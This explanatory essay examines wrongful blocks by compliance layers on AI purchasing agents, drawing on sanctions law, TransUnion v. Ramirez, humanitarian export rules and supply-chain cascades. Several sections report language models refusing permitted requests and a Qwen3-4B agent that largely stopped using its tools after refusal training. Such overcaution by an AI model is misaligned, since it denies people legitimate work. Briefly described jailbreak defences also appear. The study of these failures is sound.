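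Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make false ones. Another explanation is that people mention their authorisation mainly when a request is delicate. To test this, the researchers reworded prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, though perhaps less strongly than it appears, because they describe the reworded prompts as ones that the models had refused, and some of those might have succeeded if retried unchanged.

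The overall refusal rate also implies that only about 5% of the requests contained attack words, and a similar share mentioned authorisation. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both must therefore be based on few prompts. The researchers used text patterns to detect refusals and counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the figures include more than outright refusals.

The study covers single questions in a chat, not agents. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents, because a person can rephrase a refused question while an agent may fail silently, although some guardrails let it try again. Given the result, firms may not reduce refusals by writing "you are authorised to make these purchases" into an agent's instructions.

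### How errors add up across layers

An order may have to pass a sanctions check, a spending limit, a fraud filter and other controls, any of which can stop it. Suppose there are five checks, each of which wrongly stops 2% of permitted orders, and their errors are independent. A permitted order passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the checks together wrongly stop about 9.6%. In general, *n* independent checks with false-positive rate *f* wrongly stop a share of

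1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The total could range from 2%, if all five checks made their mistakes on the same orders, to 10%, if no two ever made a mistake on the same order. This assumes that any one check can stop an order, but a firm could combine the checks in other ways.

Adding more independent checks of the same quality to the earlier example of 10,000 purchase orders gives these results:

| Number of checks | Forbidden orders caught, out of 100 | Permitted orders flagged, out of 9,900 | Precision |
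|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 2 | 99 | 392 | 20% |
| 5 | almost 100 | 951 | 10% |

The second check catches nine more forbidden orders. The next three together catch about one more and flag another 559 permitted orders.

Errors also add up over the steps of a task. If a check wrongly stops 2% of permitted actions, a task with 20 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful stop, again assuming independence. The rate per task can therefore look alarming even when the rate per action is low. Cursor's figure of interruptions in about 7% of chats would correspond to only about 0.4% per action if each chat had 20 actions.

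Real safeguards are rarely independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old language model. All seven were defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The defences included a filter for unlikely text, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, and a prompt that encourages the main model to refuse. The researchers ran two sets of harmless prompts, first with each safeguard alone and then with all seven together. One set consists of harmless counterparts to harmful requests, and the other comes from a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal.

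| | 100 harmless counterparts | 400 over-refusal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the model with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Refused with the most restrictive single safeguard | 39% | 86% |
| Refused in at least one of the seven separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| Expected total if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Refused with all seven safeguards together | 83% | 99.5% |

In separate tests, the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts, so the total for the first set was 60% rather than the 81% expected if refusals were independent. Part of this overlap comes from counting the model's own refusals more than once. The model refuses 8% of these prompts without any safeguard, and those refusals presumably recur in all seven tests. Counting them once and treating the remaining refusals as independent lowers the expected total to about 68%, which leaves a fairly modest overlap among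 the safeguards themselves.

The assembled stack did worse than either calculation predicted. It refused every prompt that any safeguard had refused alone, plus 23 that none of them had, because some safeguards change what the others judge. The prompt that encourages refusal changes the model's instructions, and another safeguard replaces the request with several slightly garbled copies and takes a majority vote over the answers. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Testing each safeguard separately would have missed more than a quarter of the refusals.

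This experiment differs greatly from a purchasing system. A sanctions check and a spending limit both examine the same order without changing it, so the simple formula should fit them better. Their mistakes may still overlap, because a new supplier with an unusual name could trigger several checks at once. But a layer that edits an order or adds warnings to the agent's instructions could interact with other layers much as the safeguards in this experiment did.

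Even the 2% in the formula is hard to know in advance. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. One safeguard, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, then blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. A vendor may therefore honestly report a 1% false-positive rate that doesn't hold for a customer's orders.

The starting model also affects the refusal rate. Llama-2, a more cautious model, refused half of the harmless counterparts with no safeguards in place. With all seven safeguards, it refused every prompt in both sets.

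### Permission that a check cannot read

Some wrongful blocks happen because the user gave permission in a form that the check doesn't use. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a provider makes promises about its agent's behaviour and sets aside money to back them. The provider might promise, for example, that the agent will pay only merchants on an approved list. If a user complains, a program checks the record of the agent's actions against the promise, and a violation triggers a payout.

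In tests on three benchmarks, the program raised false alarms on 22 of 298 runs that contained no violation (7.4%) and detected 79.8% of the runs that did. It checks records afterwards and blocks nothing, but a compliance layer could apply the same rules in advance, and many of those false alarms would then become refusals.

Hua and colleagues trace 15 of the 22 false alarms to information stated only in ordinary language. In one task, the user gave his or her wife's address and asked the agent to email her hotel details. The agent sent the email, and the program flagged it because the address was missing from its list of approved recipients. A purchasing layer could make the same mistake if a manager wrote "go ahead and use the new valve supplier" in a message but nobody added the firm to the approved list.

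The other seven false alarms came from ambiguous rules. For example, one rule required the agent to read a document before sharing it, and the program applied this even when the user had explicitly asked the agent to share it. Some of these cases are debatable. On two of the benchmarks, three language models decided by majority vote which runs broke the rules. On the benchmark that contained the document-sharing cases, their verdicts matched human reviewers' on only 24 of 30 sampled runs.

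The researchers recommend that agents record permissions in a structured form, such as an approval that names the exact action, recipient and content. When they added such records on two benchmarks, the program detected many more violations, but false alarms rose from 20 to 22. They did not make the change on the third benchmark, which had 16 of the false alarms, including the hotel email, so it is unclear how many false alarms better records would prevent.

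A structured approval is better than a claim in a prompt, such as "my manager approved this", because the layer can verify who gave the approval instead of relying on a language model's guess.

### Changes that do not matter

A check may also stop an action because something has changed since the agent last looked. Stopping an order is sensible if someone has since withdrawn the supplier's approval. But if someone has only corrected the supplier's phone number, the order is as acceptable as before.

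*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compared checks for deciding whether an agent may still act when data changes between its decision and its action. The tests used 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. Each check was tested on 1,600 changes that did not affect whether the action was safe. The broadest check stopped the action whenever anything in the system had changed, so it wrongly stopped all 1,600. A version check, which looks only for changes to the record the agent had read, stopped 80%. A condition check stopped none, because it tested the facts that made the action acceptable, such as whether the job had still failed.

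The 80% figure reflects the test's mix of changes, because the version check stopped every harmless change to the record itself and ignored notes stored elsewhere. In a second experiment, with changes arriving at random, the check wrongly stopped 4.8% of all attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. Such a check will therefore make wrongful blocks most often in busy databases where people constantly make small edits.

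The condition check also has a weakness, because it can test only the conditions its designers wrote down. The researchers added five hazards outside those conditions, including an expired approval and a file that another program had started to use. The condition check allowed all five unsafe actions, while the version check stopped three. For the valve order, a condition check might confirm that the supplier is still approved and the price is still within the limit, but it would miss a new export restriction that nobody had added to its conditions.

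### Earlier refusals that lead to more

A language model's answer depends on the whole conversation, so earlier refusals can affect how it responds to a later, harmless request. Sun and colleagues began conversations with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal. They then gave the model ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, and counted how many it wrongly refused.

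| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 earlier refusals | 20 earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |

The effect was large for the Llama models and almost absent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gemma4-4B refused many ordinary tasks even when the conversation contained no earlier refusals, so most of its refusals of such tasks had another cause.

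The researchers wrote these refusals into the conversation to see whether examples would make the models safer. They did not test what happens when an outside layer blocks an agent by mistake. The refusal message left in the agent's history could plausibly make it more reluctant to place the next order, even if the layer would allow it. But a message from a tool may affect a model differently from a refusal in its own words.

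Training a model on refusals can have a similar effect that lasts beyond one conversation. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that combined refusals of harmful requests with correct tool use. In their main test, the share of harmful requests the model handled safely rose from 44.1% to 91.4%. But on a separate test of harmless multi-step tasks, its success rate fell from 64% to 17%, because it largely stopped using its tools. A firm using this agent would find few refusals in its compliance layer's log, even though the agent finished very little work.

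### A test with no wrongful blocks

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a compliance layer that blocked none of 493 authorised actions and 490 of 507 unauthorised ones. The layer sits between an AI agent and a simulated robot arm on a moving base. Before each action, it checks whether the robot has permission, whether the location is off limits and whether a person must approve the action first.

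The layer made no false rejections in 493 trials, so its true rate of false rejections in this simulation is very likely below about 0.6%. However, the simulation was an easy test, because every action came with a description in a fixed format that listed the permissions it needed, its level of risk and the settings in which the robot could perform it. The layer compared this description with explicit rules, and the line between authorised and unauthorised actions was always clear. It never had to interpret a manager's message or decide whether two similar names belonged to the same firm. Five simpler systems in the same experiment, including one with no checks at all, also made no false rejections.

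Qin and colleagues give the same explanation and expect false rejections in real use, where the boundaries are less clear. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal those errors, because the simulation contains no doubtful cases. The researchers recommend that operators record legitimate requests that the layer rejects, sorted by type of action and setting. For the factory, someone would check a sample of blocked orders, including those for which the agent later found another supplier.

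## Wrongful exclusion of suppliers and customers

Wrongful exclusion occurs when a person or firm loses a customer, a supplier or a market because of a wrongful block. For example, a valve supplier may lose an order after a compliance check produces a mistaken name match.

If the supplier really is the sanctioned firm, it loses just as much from the refusal, but the law requires the exclusion. If the factory refuses because it found a cheaper valve elsewhere, it is making an ordinary commercial choice, which firms are generally free to do.

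Overcompliance is harder to classify because that same freedom usually allows a firm to turn down lawful business. The factory's rule, for example, excludes every supplier from the sanctioned firm's home country. If the managers know what the law permits and prefer to avoid the country anyway, they have made a commercial decision, though perhaps a bad one. If they wrote the rule because they thought the sanctions covered the whole country, the rule rests on a mistake and the exclusion is wrongful. The supplier can't tell which happened, because it loses the order either way. An auditor could, but only if someone at the factory recorded the reason for the rule.

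### Flags that no one acts on

A compliance flag excludes people only when someone acts on it. This distinction mattered in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a credit bureau that checked people against OFAC's sanctions list. TransUnion sells reports on consumers to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began to offer an extra check, which added an alert to a consumer's report if their first and last names matched those of someone on the list. Because the software compared only names, it flagged many law-abiding people who shared a name with a listed terrorist or drug trafficker.

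Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California in February 2011 to buy a car. He had agreed a price when the dealer ran a credit check, saw an alert from TransUnion and refused to sell to him because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day, and the copy he received did not mention the alert. TransUnion told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but did not explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a planned trip to Mexico, and TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

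TransUnion already knew about the problem. Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, sued it in 2005 for matching her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. Cortez won, and an appeals court called TransUnion's failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible". TransUnion then required names to match exactly and changed "match" to "potential match", but it still did not compare birth dates.

Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. Both sides agreed that in those months TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of them, but not on the other 6,332. A jury awarded each person about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

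The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose inaccurate alerts had been sent to businesses could sue over them in federal court. Anyone who seeks damages there must have suffered a concrete harm, which need not be financial but must resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation, which requires that the statement reach a third party. The majority compared an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

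The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion might have sent their alerts out at any time. The majority replied that such a risk may justify an order to prevent the harm, but does not by itself justify damages. The 6,332 further argued that the agreed figures covered only seven of the 46 months for which the law allowed claims, so many of them had probably had an alert sent out in another month. The majority took this argument more seriously, but answered that the plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted these people and proved it.

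Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to accurate reporting, and that violating such a right had long been enough to sue. The majority feared that this would let Congress authorise anyone to sue over any breach of regulation. Thomas added that the 6,332 class members should succeed even under the majority's test, because TransUnion had sent out alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, and because a letter that calls someone a potential terrorist is harmful in itself. Justice Kagan, who also wrote a dissent, disputed that it was speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell theirs.

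The two sides disagreed about who could sue, but neither defended the alerts. According to the appeals court, TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate. But the case doesn't show how many people businesses turned away because of the alerts. Alerts about the 1,853 people reached businesses, but the trial evidence included only one refusal, Ramirez's own. Some of the other businesses may have ignored the alert or checked a birth date.

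With a hard block, no such gap separates the alert from the refusal. Much like the people whose alerts stayed in the file, a flagged supplier loses nothing until an agent tries to order from it. The order then fails immediately, with no salesman to check the supplier's details. Kagan's argument about risk is therefore stronger for a compliance layer than it was for TransUnion, because the layer is designed to refuse flagged orders.

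### Why firms refuse more than the law requires

The dealership lost very little by refusing Ramirez, since his wife bought the same car. If it had sold a car to a real terrorist, it could have faced a penalty. This imbalance is the main incentive for overcompliance.

Put simply, a firm that considers only its own profit makes a deal if

*b* > *pF*,

where *b* is its gain from the deal, *F* the penalty for a violation and *p* the probability of having to pay it. Suppose the valve supplier is $20 cheaper than the next-best one, and the factory sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100, so the factory refuses. An analyst could settle the doubt about the name for $30, but that is also more than the $20 saving. The supplier might lose a customer worth thousands of dollars a year, and its loss appears nowhere in the calculation.

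The legal scholar Verdier, in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, uses similar reasoning to argue that overcompliance is a rational response to uncertainty. Overcompliance takes three main forms. A bank may cut all ties with a foreign bank when sanctions forbid only certain services. It may drop a company that is not under sanctions because one of its executives is. A European firm may follow American sanctions that do not bind it.

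Firms have reason to fear penalties even when they try to comply. The US Department of Commerce fined FedEx for delivering packages of restricted goods to prohibited destinations. FedEx protested that it carries millions of packages a day without knowing what is in them, but an appeals court accepted that it could be liable anyway. Verdier warns that a carrier's only practical defence may be to leave a market, which would leave thousands of legal packages undelivered because of a few illegal ones.

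Trying to follow the exact limits of the law can look like evasion. Some foreign banks removed the names of sanctioned parties or countries from payment messages before sending the messages to American banks. They said that their own staff had already checked the payments and that they wanted to avoid needless stops by the American banks' filters, but many still paid large fines.

Firms also exclude customers for reasons that have less to do with penalties. A customer who is legal to serve today may be sanctioned next month, and a firm that operates in several countries may find it easiest to follow the strictest rules everywhere. Reputation also matters. More than 1,200 companies left Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, according to one list that Verdier cites, and many of them left although no sanction required it. Clearer law would not have kept these firms in Russia if they left because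 of public opinion.

The effect should be greatest on small deals. A firm will pay for legal advice to save a large contract, but even a modest review can cost more than the profit on a small one. Verdier makes this point about payments for humanitarian aid, which banks are allowed to process but may find unprofitable, and the same reasoning applies to an order for a $40 valve. An AI agent could reduce the imbalance if it made reviews much cheaper, for example by asking the supplier for a registration number. But the answer won't help if the firm's compliance layer can only allow or block the deal and can't take new information into account.

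### Whether overcompliance does harm

Verdier identifies three kinds of damage in the debate. Businesses lose lawful trade because they are afraid of it or because a bank refuses to handle the payment. Governments lose control of their policy, since sanctions aimed at a few people begin to work like a ban on a whole country. Innocent third parties also suffer, especially when food, medicine or aid can't reach a country despite being exempt from the sanctions.

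Verdier is sceptical about the first two. Businesses would gain most if there were no sanctions, so their losses don't prove that the current amount of caution is wrong. Governments may also have good reasons to leave the rules somewhat vague, because some states organise the evasion of sanctions and can use a precise rule to work out how to get around it. Sanctions also often put pressure on a government by hurting its country's economy, including people who have done nothing wrong. Firms that withdraw further than the law requires may add to this pressure. Verdier concludes that overcompliance is less worrying than most commentators suggest, except when it harms innocent third parties.

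This defence depends on a connection between the refused party and the target of the sanctions. It might cover a refusal to deal with an unlisted Russian manufacturer, but it fails for Ramirez and the valve supplier, who share only a name with the target, so refusing them puts no pressure on anybody. Verdier makes the same distinction about money-laundering checks, where blocking an innocent payment does substantial harm and has no benefit.

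Vagueness is also less useful inside a firm's own software. A government may want evaders to be unsure where the limit is, but a compliance layer needs a definite rule. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to allow or block unclear cases, and has more incentive to block them. The layer then applies that decision to every order, including those a lawyer would have approved.

### Relief supplies and the two sources of harm

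Humanitarian aid is a useful test because few people want to stop it, yet it often has to pass through countries under sanctions. In *Safeguarding humanitarian action beyond financial sanctions*, a report for the think tank ODI Global, Gillard and Alderson (2025) examine restrictions on goods rather than money. They reviewed documents, interviewed representatives of aid organisations and governments between April and October 2025, and held a consultation that June. The American and British departments in charge of these restrictions did not give interviews, although the British one answered written questions. The report describes how shipments get stuck but does not measure how often this happens.

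Some of the harm comes from the law itself. After the 2023 earthquake in Syria and Türkiye, aid organisations needed equipment to assess the damage and repair critical infrastructure. Much of this equipment was listed as "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military uses, or fell under other export restrictions. The organisations had to apply for export licences, which slowed the response. Approval can often take several months. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles American licences, processed these applications within 5 to 10 business days, but this was still a long delay for earthquake relief.

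The equipment in this example was on the list, and an exporter that waited for its licence was complying with the law rather than overcomplying. Nobody misread a rule or matched the wrong name, so a more accurate check would not have helped. In the terms used for AI agents, the rule lacked an exception that the case needed.

The law can also be inconsistent. American financial sanctions on Syria had broad exemptions for aid, but until August 2025 separate American rules required aid organisations to obtain a licence for most goods with more than 10% American content. An organisation could therefore be allowed to pay for a generator but still need a licence to send it.

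Other harm comes from firms that restrict more than the law requires. Gillard and Alderson report that some software companies refused to provide services in certain places even after an aid organisation had obtained the necessary licence. Some suppliers stopped bidding for humanitarian contracts in countries they considered risky, which reduced supply and raised prices. Software companies have reason to be cautious, since US regulators fined Microsoft in 2023 for unauthorised use of its products in several restricted places.

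One of these cases closely resembles a hard block by a compliance layer. Software companies use location checks to switch off their products in restricted territory. In Ukraine, inaccurate checks cut off online video services well outside the Russian-occupied regions where the restrictions applied. The rule was correct, and the software presumably responded correctly to the location it had, but that location was wrong.

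A third group of cases falls between the two because the law is unclear. European rules on dual-use goods also cover "brokering", and some banks have refused to transfer money for buying such goods because they thought the transfer might count as brokering. When this blocked a payment for solar panels, the aid organisation used the money for other purposes so that the project could continue. Companies have declined to supply air-safety equipment to Kabul airport, saying that an arms embargo might cover it. The embargo does not list the goods it covers, and there is no procedure for asking whether an item is covered. Gillard and Alderson suspect that some companies use this uncertainty as an excuse when they have other reasons to stay away.

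The report's main recommendation is a general exception that would let goods for humanitarian work through without a licence. Its model is a 2022 UN Security Council resolution that created such an exception for UN financial sanctions. Failing that, governments could issue general licences that cover every organisation meeting certain conditions. At present, most organisations apply one by one, and officials review many nearly identical applications. This takes time on both sides, and a project with a six-month grant may end before its licence arrives.

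One argument for individual licences is that governments want to know whether an applicant can keep control of the goods, since a truck or satellite phone could end up with an armed group. Gillard and Alderson try to meet this concern in their proposal on computers and software by limiting the exception to items the organisation keeps. That seems reasonable for laptops, but it would be less useful for water pumps or generators that an organisation means to leave behind.

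A general exception would reduce the harm caused by the law itself more than the harm caused by overcompliance, because it permits a bank or supplier to act but does not require it to. Banks still refuse some aid payments despite the exceptions in financial sanctions. An exception also works only if the compliance check can detect it. In one case, customs officers blocked an export because the paperwork did not show that the supplier was acting for an organisation with an exemption. A purchasing agent's compliance layer could make the same mistake if the order had no field for the buyer's exemption.

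### When the importer has to prove innocence

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a US law in force since June 2022, customs officers must presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region or by companies on a special list, and must keep those goods out. Most checks do the reverse and let a shipment through unless there is evidence against it. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*, the presumption holds unless the head of the agency finds clear and convincing evidence that the goods involved no forced labour, or that the Act does not apply to them.

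U.S. Customs and Border Protection publishes counts of the shipments it stops, releases and refuses. Its *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2024) covers electronics up to September 2024. Law firms and consultants have reported the agency's figures for other periods. Ropes & Gray's *Updated Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Stats Released* gives an early total that seems to run to August 2023. CT Strategies' *CBP Forced Labor Enforcement FY2025 (YTD)* covers part of fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, and Troutman's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) covers the full year. Many shipments were still awaiting a decision, so the table also shows the share released among those that had received one.

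| Shipments | Stopped | Released | Refused entry | Released, of all stopped | Released, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries, from June 2022 to about August 2023 (Ropes & Gray) | 5,346 | 2,033 | 2,325 | 38% | 47% |
| Electronics only, June 2022 to September 2024 (U.S. Customs and Border Protection) | 4,856 | 2,916 | 1,271 | 60% | 70% |
| All industries, part of fiscal 2025 (CT Strategies) | 5,831 | 323 | 4,219 | 5.5% | 7% |
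| All industries, fiscal 2025 (Troutman) | about 7,325 | about 480 | not given | 6.5% | not given |

The release rate fell steeply in fiscal 2025. Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* reports an average of about 50% before the second Trump administration and about 35% for all years including 2025. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* reports that the statistics now use revised definitions and count each import transaction separately, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But the new method can't explain most of the fall, since the part-year count from before the change already shows a rate of 5.5%. Delay can't explain it either, because the rate would have reached only 28% even if the agency had later released every shipment then awaiting a decision.

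It is less clear what did change. Officers may have demanded better evidence or stopped different goods. Electronics had a much higher release rate than the early average for all industries, so a shift towards other products could lower the overall rate without any change in standards. Troutman notes that car and aircraft parts were among the fastest-growing categories. Priorities also changed during the year. CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* reports that the agency stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, a figure that reflects enforcement more than the amount of forced labour.

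A released shipment was not necessarily stopped wrongly, so the release rate, which was about 38% at first and 6.5% in 2025, is not the share of wrongful stops. The importer may have shown that the goods had no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, so the Act never applied. Or the Act may have applied and the importer may have proved that nobody used forced labour. The published figures do not separate the two. In either case, the officer may have had good reason to stop the shipment, given what the documents showed at the time. A release could even be a mistake, if the importer's records were convincing but false.

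Customs refuses entry to goods when the importer does not overcome the presumption that they involved forced labour. An innocent importer can easily fail to do this, so a refusal doesn't prove that forced labour was involved. According to the law firm Troutman, battery makers often mix materials from several sources, which makes it hard to trace a shipment back to a mine. Their suppliers may also refuse to reveal where they buy because that information is commercially confidential. The firm says that customs expects documents specific to each transaction and product, and that general certificates from suppliers are not enough in high-risk industries.

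Cost also affects whether importers try to get a shipment released. If tracing the materials costs $50,000, an importer might pay it to save $600,000 of batteries but abandon $20,000 of car parts. These amounts are hypothetical, but the stopped electronics shipments were worth about $626,000 on average. Troutman sees a recent shift towards cheaper goods among the stopped shipments. If so, more importers may be giving up, which would lower the release rate even if the goods were no more likely to involve forced labour.

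To measure wrongful stops, someone would have to investigate a random sample of released and refused shipments and find out how the goods were made. This is nearly impossible in Xinjiang, and that difficulty is also the best argument for the presumption. An officer can't detect forced labour by inspecting a battery at a port. If customs had to prove it for each shipment, almost everything would get through. The importer is in a better position to find out, because it chooses its suppliers and can make audits a condition of the contract.

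The presumption also relies on a belief that forced labour is common in the region. The Capitol Forum's *Trump's U.S. Customs Border Patrol Reduced Policing Forced Labor Violations* cites the US State Department on a network of 1,200 state-run camps where Uyghurs and members of other minorities are forced to work. If forced labour is that common, refusing all goods from the region would seldom be wrong. Wrongly admitting a shipment is also more serious than wrongly refusing one, because the workers who made the goods have lost their freedom, whereas an importer loses money.

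These arguments are strong for goods that come from Xinjiang but weaker when an officer only suspects a link, because the high rate of forced labour in Xinjiang is little evidence about a battery made elsewhere. Troutman reports that importers struggle to clear their goods even in these cases. The burden is heavier for small firms, which have less power to demand records from a supplier.

A factory could write a similar presumption into its compliance layer, for example by refusing every new supplier that has not proved its identity and the origin of its goods. The justification would be much weaker, because very few valve suppliers are under sanctions and most could easily send a registration number if asked. A supplier that an agent silently passes over also doesn't know that it has something to prove, as an importer does when customs stops its goods.

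### Blocks on a whole class

Firms sometimes refuse an entire group because checking each member costs too much. Banks call this de-risking when they drop a category of customers, such as money-transfer companies or people from a certain country. The incentive is the same as for a single small deal, where the check costs more than the deal earns. If a typical customer in the group earns the bank $50 a year and a proper check costs $200, the bank saves money by refusing them all, even if it expects nearly all of them to be innocent.

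The formula for precision shows how crude this is. A class block catches every violation within the group and also stops every permitted action, so its detection rate and its false-positive rate are both 100%. With *d* = 1 and *f* = 1, the formula reduces to

precision = *b*,

the base rate of violations in the group. If one customer in 1,000 is laundering money, the bank refuses 999 innocent customers for each guilty one. If half of a group's goods involve forced labour, a ban on the group is right half the time. The block itself does nothing to tell the guilty from the innocent, so its accuracy depends entirely on how someone has drawn the boundaries of the group.

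The presumption against goods from Xinjiang blocks a whole class of goods, but an importer can try to prove that its shipment is an exception. A bank that closes every account held by citizens of one country may offer them no such chance. Verdier considers this kind of de-risking a real concern because it can cut large numbers of people off from the banking system without reducing crime.

AI agents could become such a class themselves. Suppose a bank refuses all payment requests from agents that other companies run. It might argue that it can't tell whether the customer approved a payment, that a criminal could trick the agent, and that the bank might have to refund the money. These are serious concerns, and checking each request may cost more than the few cents the bank earns from the payment. But the refusal would also stop the factory's agent from paying for a valve that its manager had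 approved.

Under a narrower rule, the bank would admit only agents that present a verifiable approval for the exact amount and recipient. It would have to build a way to check these approvals, while a ban costs almost nothing to set up. If the bank offers its own agent, it may also have a commercial motive, because a ban on outside agents removes the competition. The bank could still be sincere about safety, but neither the customer nor the agent's maker could easily tell whether it chose the ban for compliance or commercial reasons.

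## How one blocked supplier disrupts others

A wrongful block can harm firms that weren't involved in the refused deal. If a factory stops because it lacks a part, its customers run short, and so may their customers. Its other suppliers also lose sales while it is idle. This spread of disruption to customers, suppliers and their partners is called a cascade. Most blocks won't start one, because the agent will buy a similar part elsewhere. But a few could delay output worth thousands of times as much as the refused order.

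The disruption spreads only if the buyer can't quickly replace the blocked supplier. Dozens of sellers may stock a standard valve, but a valve built to fit one machine may have only one maker. Even when other makers exist, the buyer needs time to find one, test its part and get it delivered. The buyer's stock can cover some or all of that time. Once it runs out, the damage depends on how many products contain the blocked supplier's part, either directly or inside another component.

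### A $2 part and $30 million of output

Suppose the valve supplier also sells a $2 valve to a larger factory, which puts one in each of the 1,000 machines it builds a day. The machines sell for $30,000 each. The factory has no valves in stock, no other valve fits, and its compliance layer has just blocked the supplier. Without $2,000 worth of valves a day, the factory can't finish $30 million worth of machines a day.

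A common way to estimate the cost of such a shock is to look at how much buyers spend on the input, which would make the valve seem unimportant. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, show that this works in the long run but can be badly wrong in the short run. Suppose the makers of an input become less productive by a fraction δ, and call products that consumers buy final goods. For small shocks,

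long-run loss ≈ δ × spending on the input,

while for shocks of any size,

short-run loss ≤ δ × value of all final goods whose supply chains use the input.

The long-run formula is a version of Hulten's theorem (1978). If chips become 5% harder to make, the economy eventually moves enough workers and materials into chipmaking to compensate, at a cost of about 5% of what it already spent on chips. In the short run nobody can make that adjustment, so a 5% drop in chip supply can cut the output of every product that contains a chip by 5%. In Elliott and Jackson's example, a $500 billion chip market supports $5 trillion of final goods, so the same 5% shock costs about $25 billion in the long run and $250 billion in the short run.

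The short-run loss is calculated step by step. The producer hit by the shock cuts its output and reduces deliveries to all its customers by the same percentage. Each customer then makes only as much as its scarcest input allows and passes the shortage on to its own customers. The calculation repeats until no firm's output changes. This can take many rounds if the network contains loops, for example if a steelworks needs machines from a factory that needs its steel.

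In the valve example, the block holds up as much as $30 million of output a day until another firm can supply the part. The long run begins then, and if the new valve costs $2.20, the block costs the factory an extra $200 a day.

The $30 million is an upper bound. The short-run model fixes suppliers, prices and production methods, so the factory can't pay more for a scarce valve or redesign the machine to do without it. Even under those assumptions, the loss is smaller if the factory has a second supplier or if competitors make the same product without the valve. The loss reaches $30 million if, for instance, the shock hits every maker of an input and all producers of each good use the same inputs.

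The calculation also assumes that the factory never makes up the lost production with overtime. It measures lost output, which is greater than lost profit because the factory saves the cost of materials for machines it doesn't build. But if other factories can't work without the machines, the machines are not final goods, and the calculation should use the value of what those factories would have made. The bound could then be well above $30 million.

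Stocks and second suppliers make a large difference. The table shows how much output a block would hold up if the factory needed 14 days to find a replacement supplier.

| Valves in stock | Second supplier | Output held up |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $420 million |
| None | Covers half the need | $210 million |
| Enough for 10 days | None | $120 million |
| Enough for 10 days | Covers half the need | None |

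In the last row, the stock lasts 20 days because the factory draws on it for only half its valves.

Stocks also delayed the damage in a much larger simulation. In *Firm-level Propagation of the Effect of the Disruption of International Trade*, Inoue and Todo modelled more than a million Japanese firms and four million links between them, then cut the firms' imports of materials and parts. An 80% cut had almost no effect if it lasted two weeks, because the firms in the model hold nine days of stock on average. A four-week cut reduced the value of Japanese production by 18.1%, and a two-month cut reduced it by 47.5%. The two-month loss was 41.1 trillion yen, about seven times the value of the missing imports.

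The loss also grew faster than the cut in imports. A two-month cut of 40% cost 10 trillion yen, only about a quarter as much as the 80% cut, because firms could still replace much of what was missing. In a four-week disruption, losses were larger if the affected importers had many direct customers. Over two months, how far upstream the importers were mattered more, since the shortage had time to pass through several firms. These results come from a model whose main version does not let firms turn to new suppliers. Versions that allowed this produced smaller losses.

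### What happens when a supplier fails

The best evidence from real firms comes from natural disasters, which disrupt some suppliers and spare others more or less at random. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. American listed companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so the researchers could trace who bought from whom. They compared customers that had a supplier in a disaster area with customers that did not. To avoid counting direct damage to a customer, they excluded pairs of firms headquartered within 300 miles of each other.

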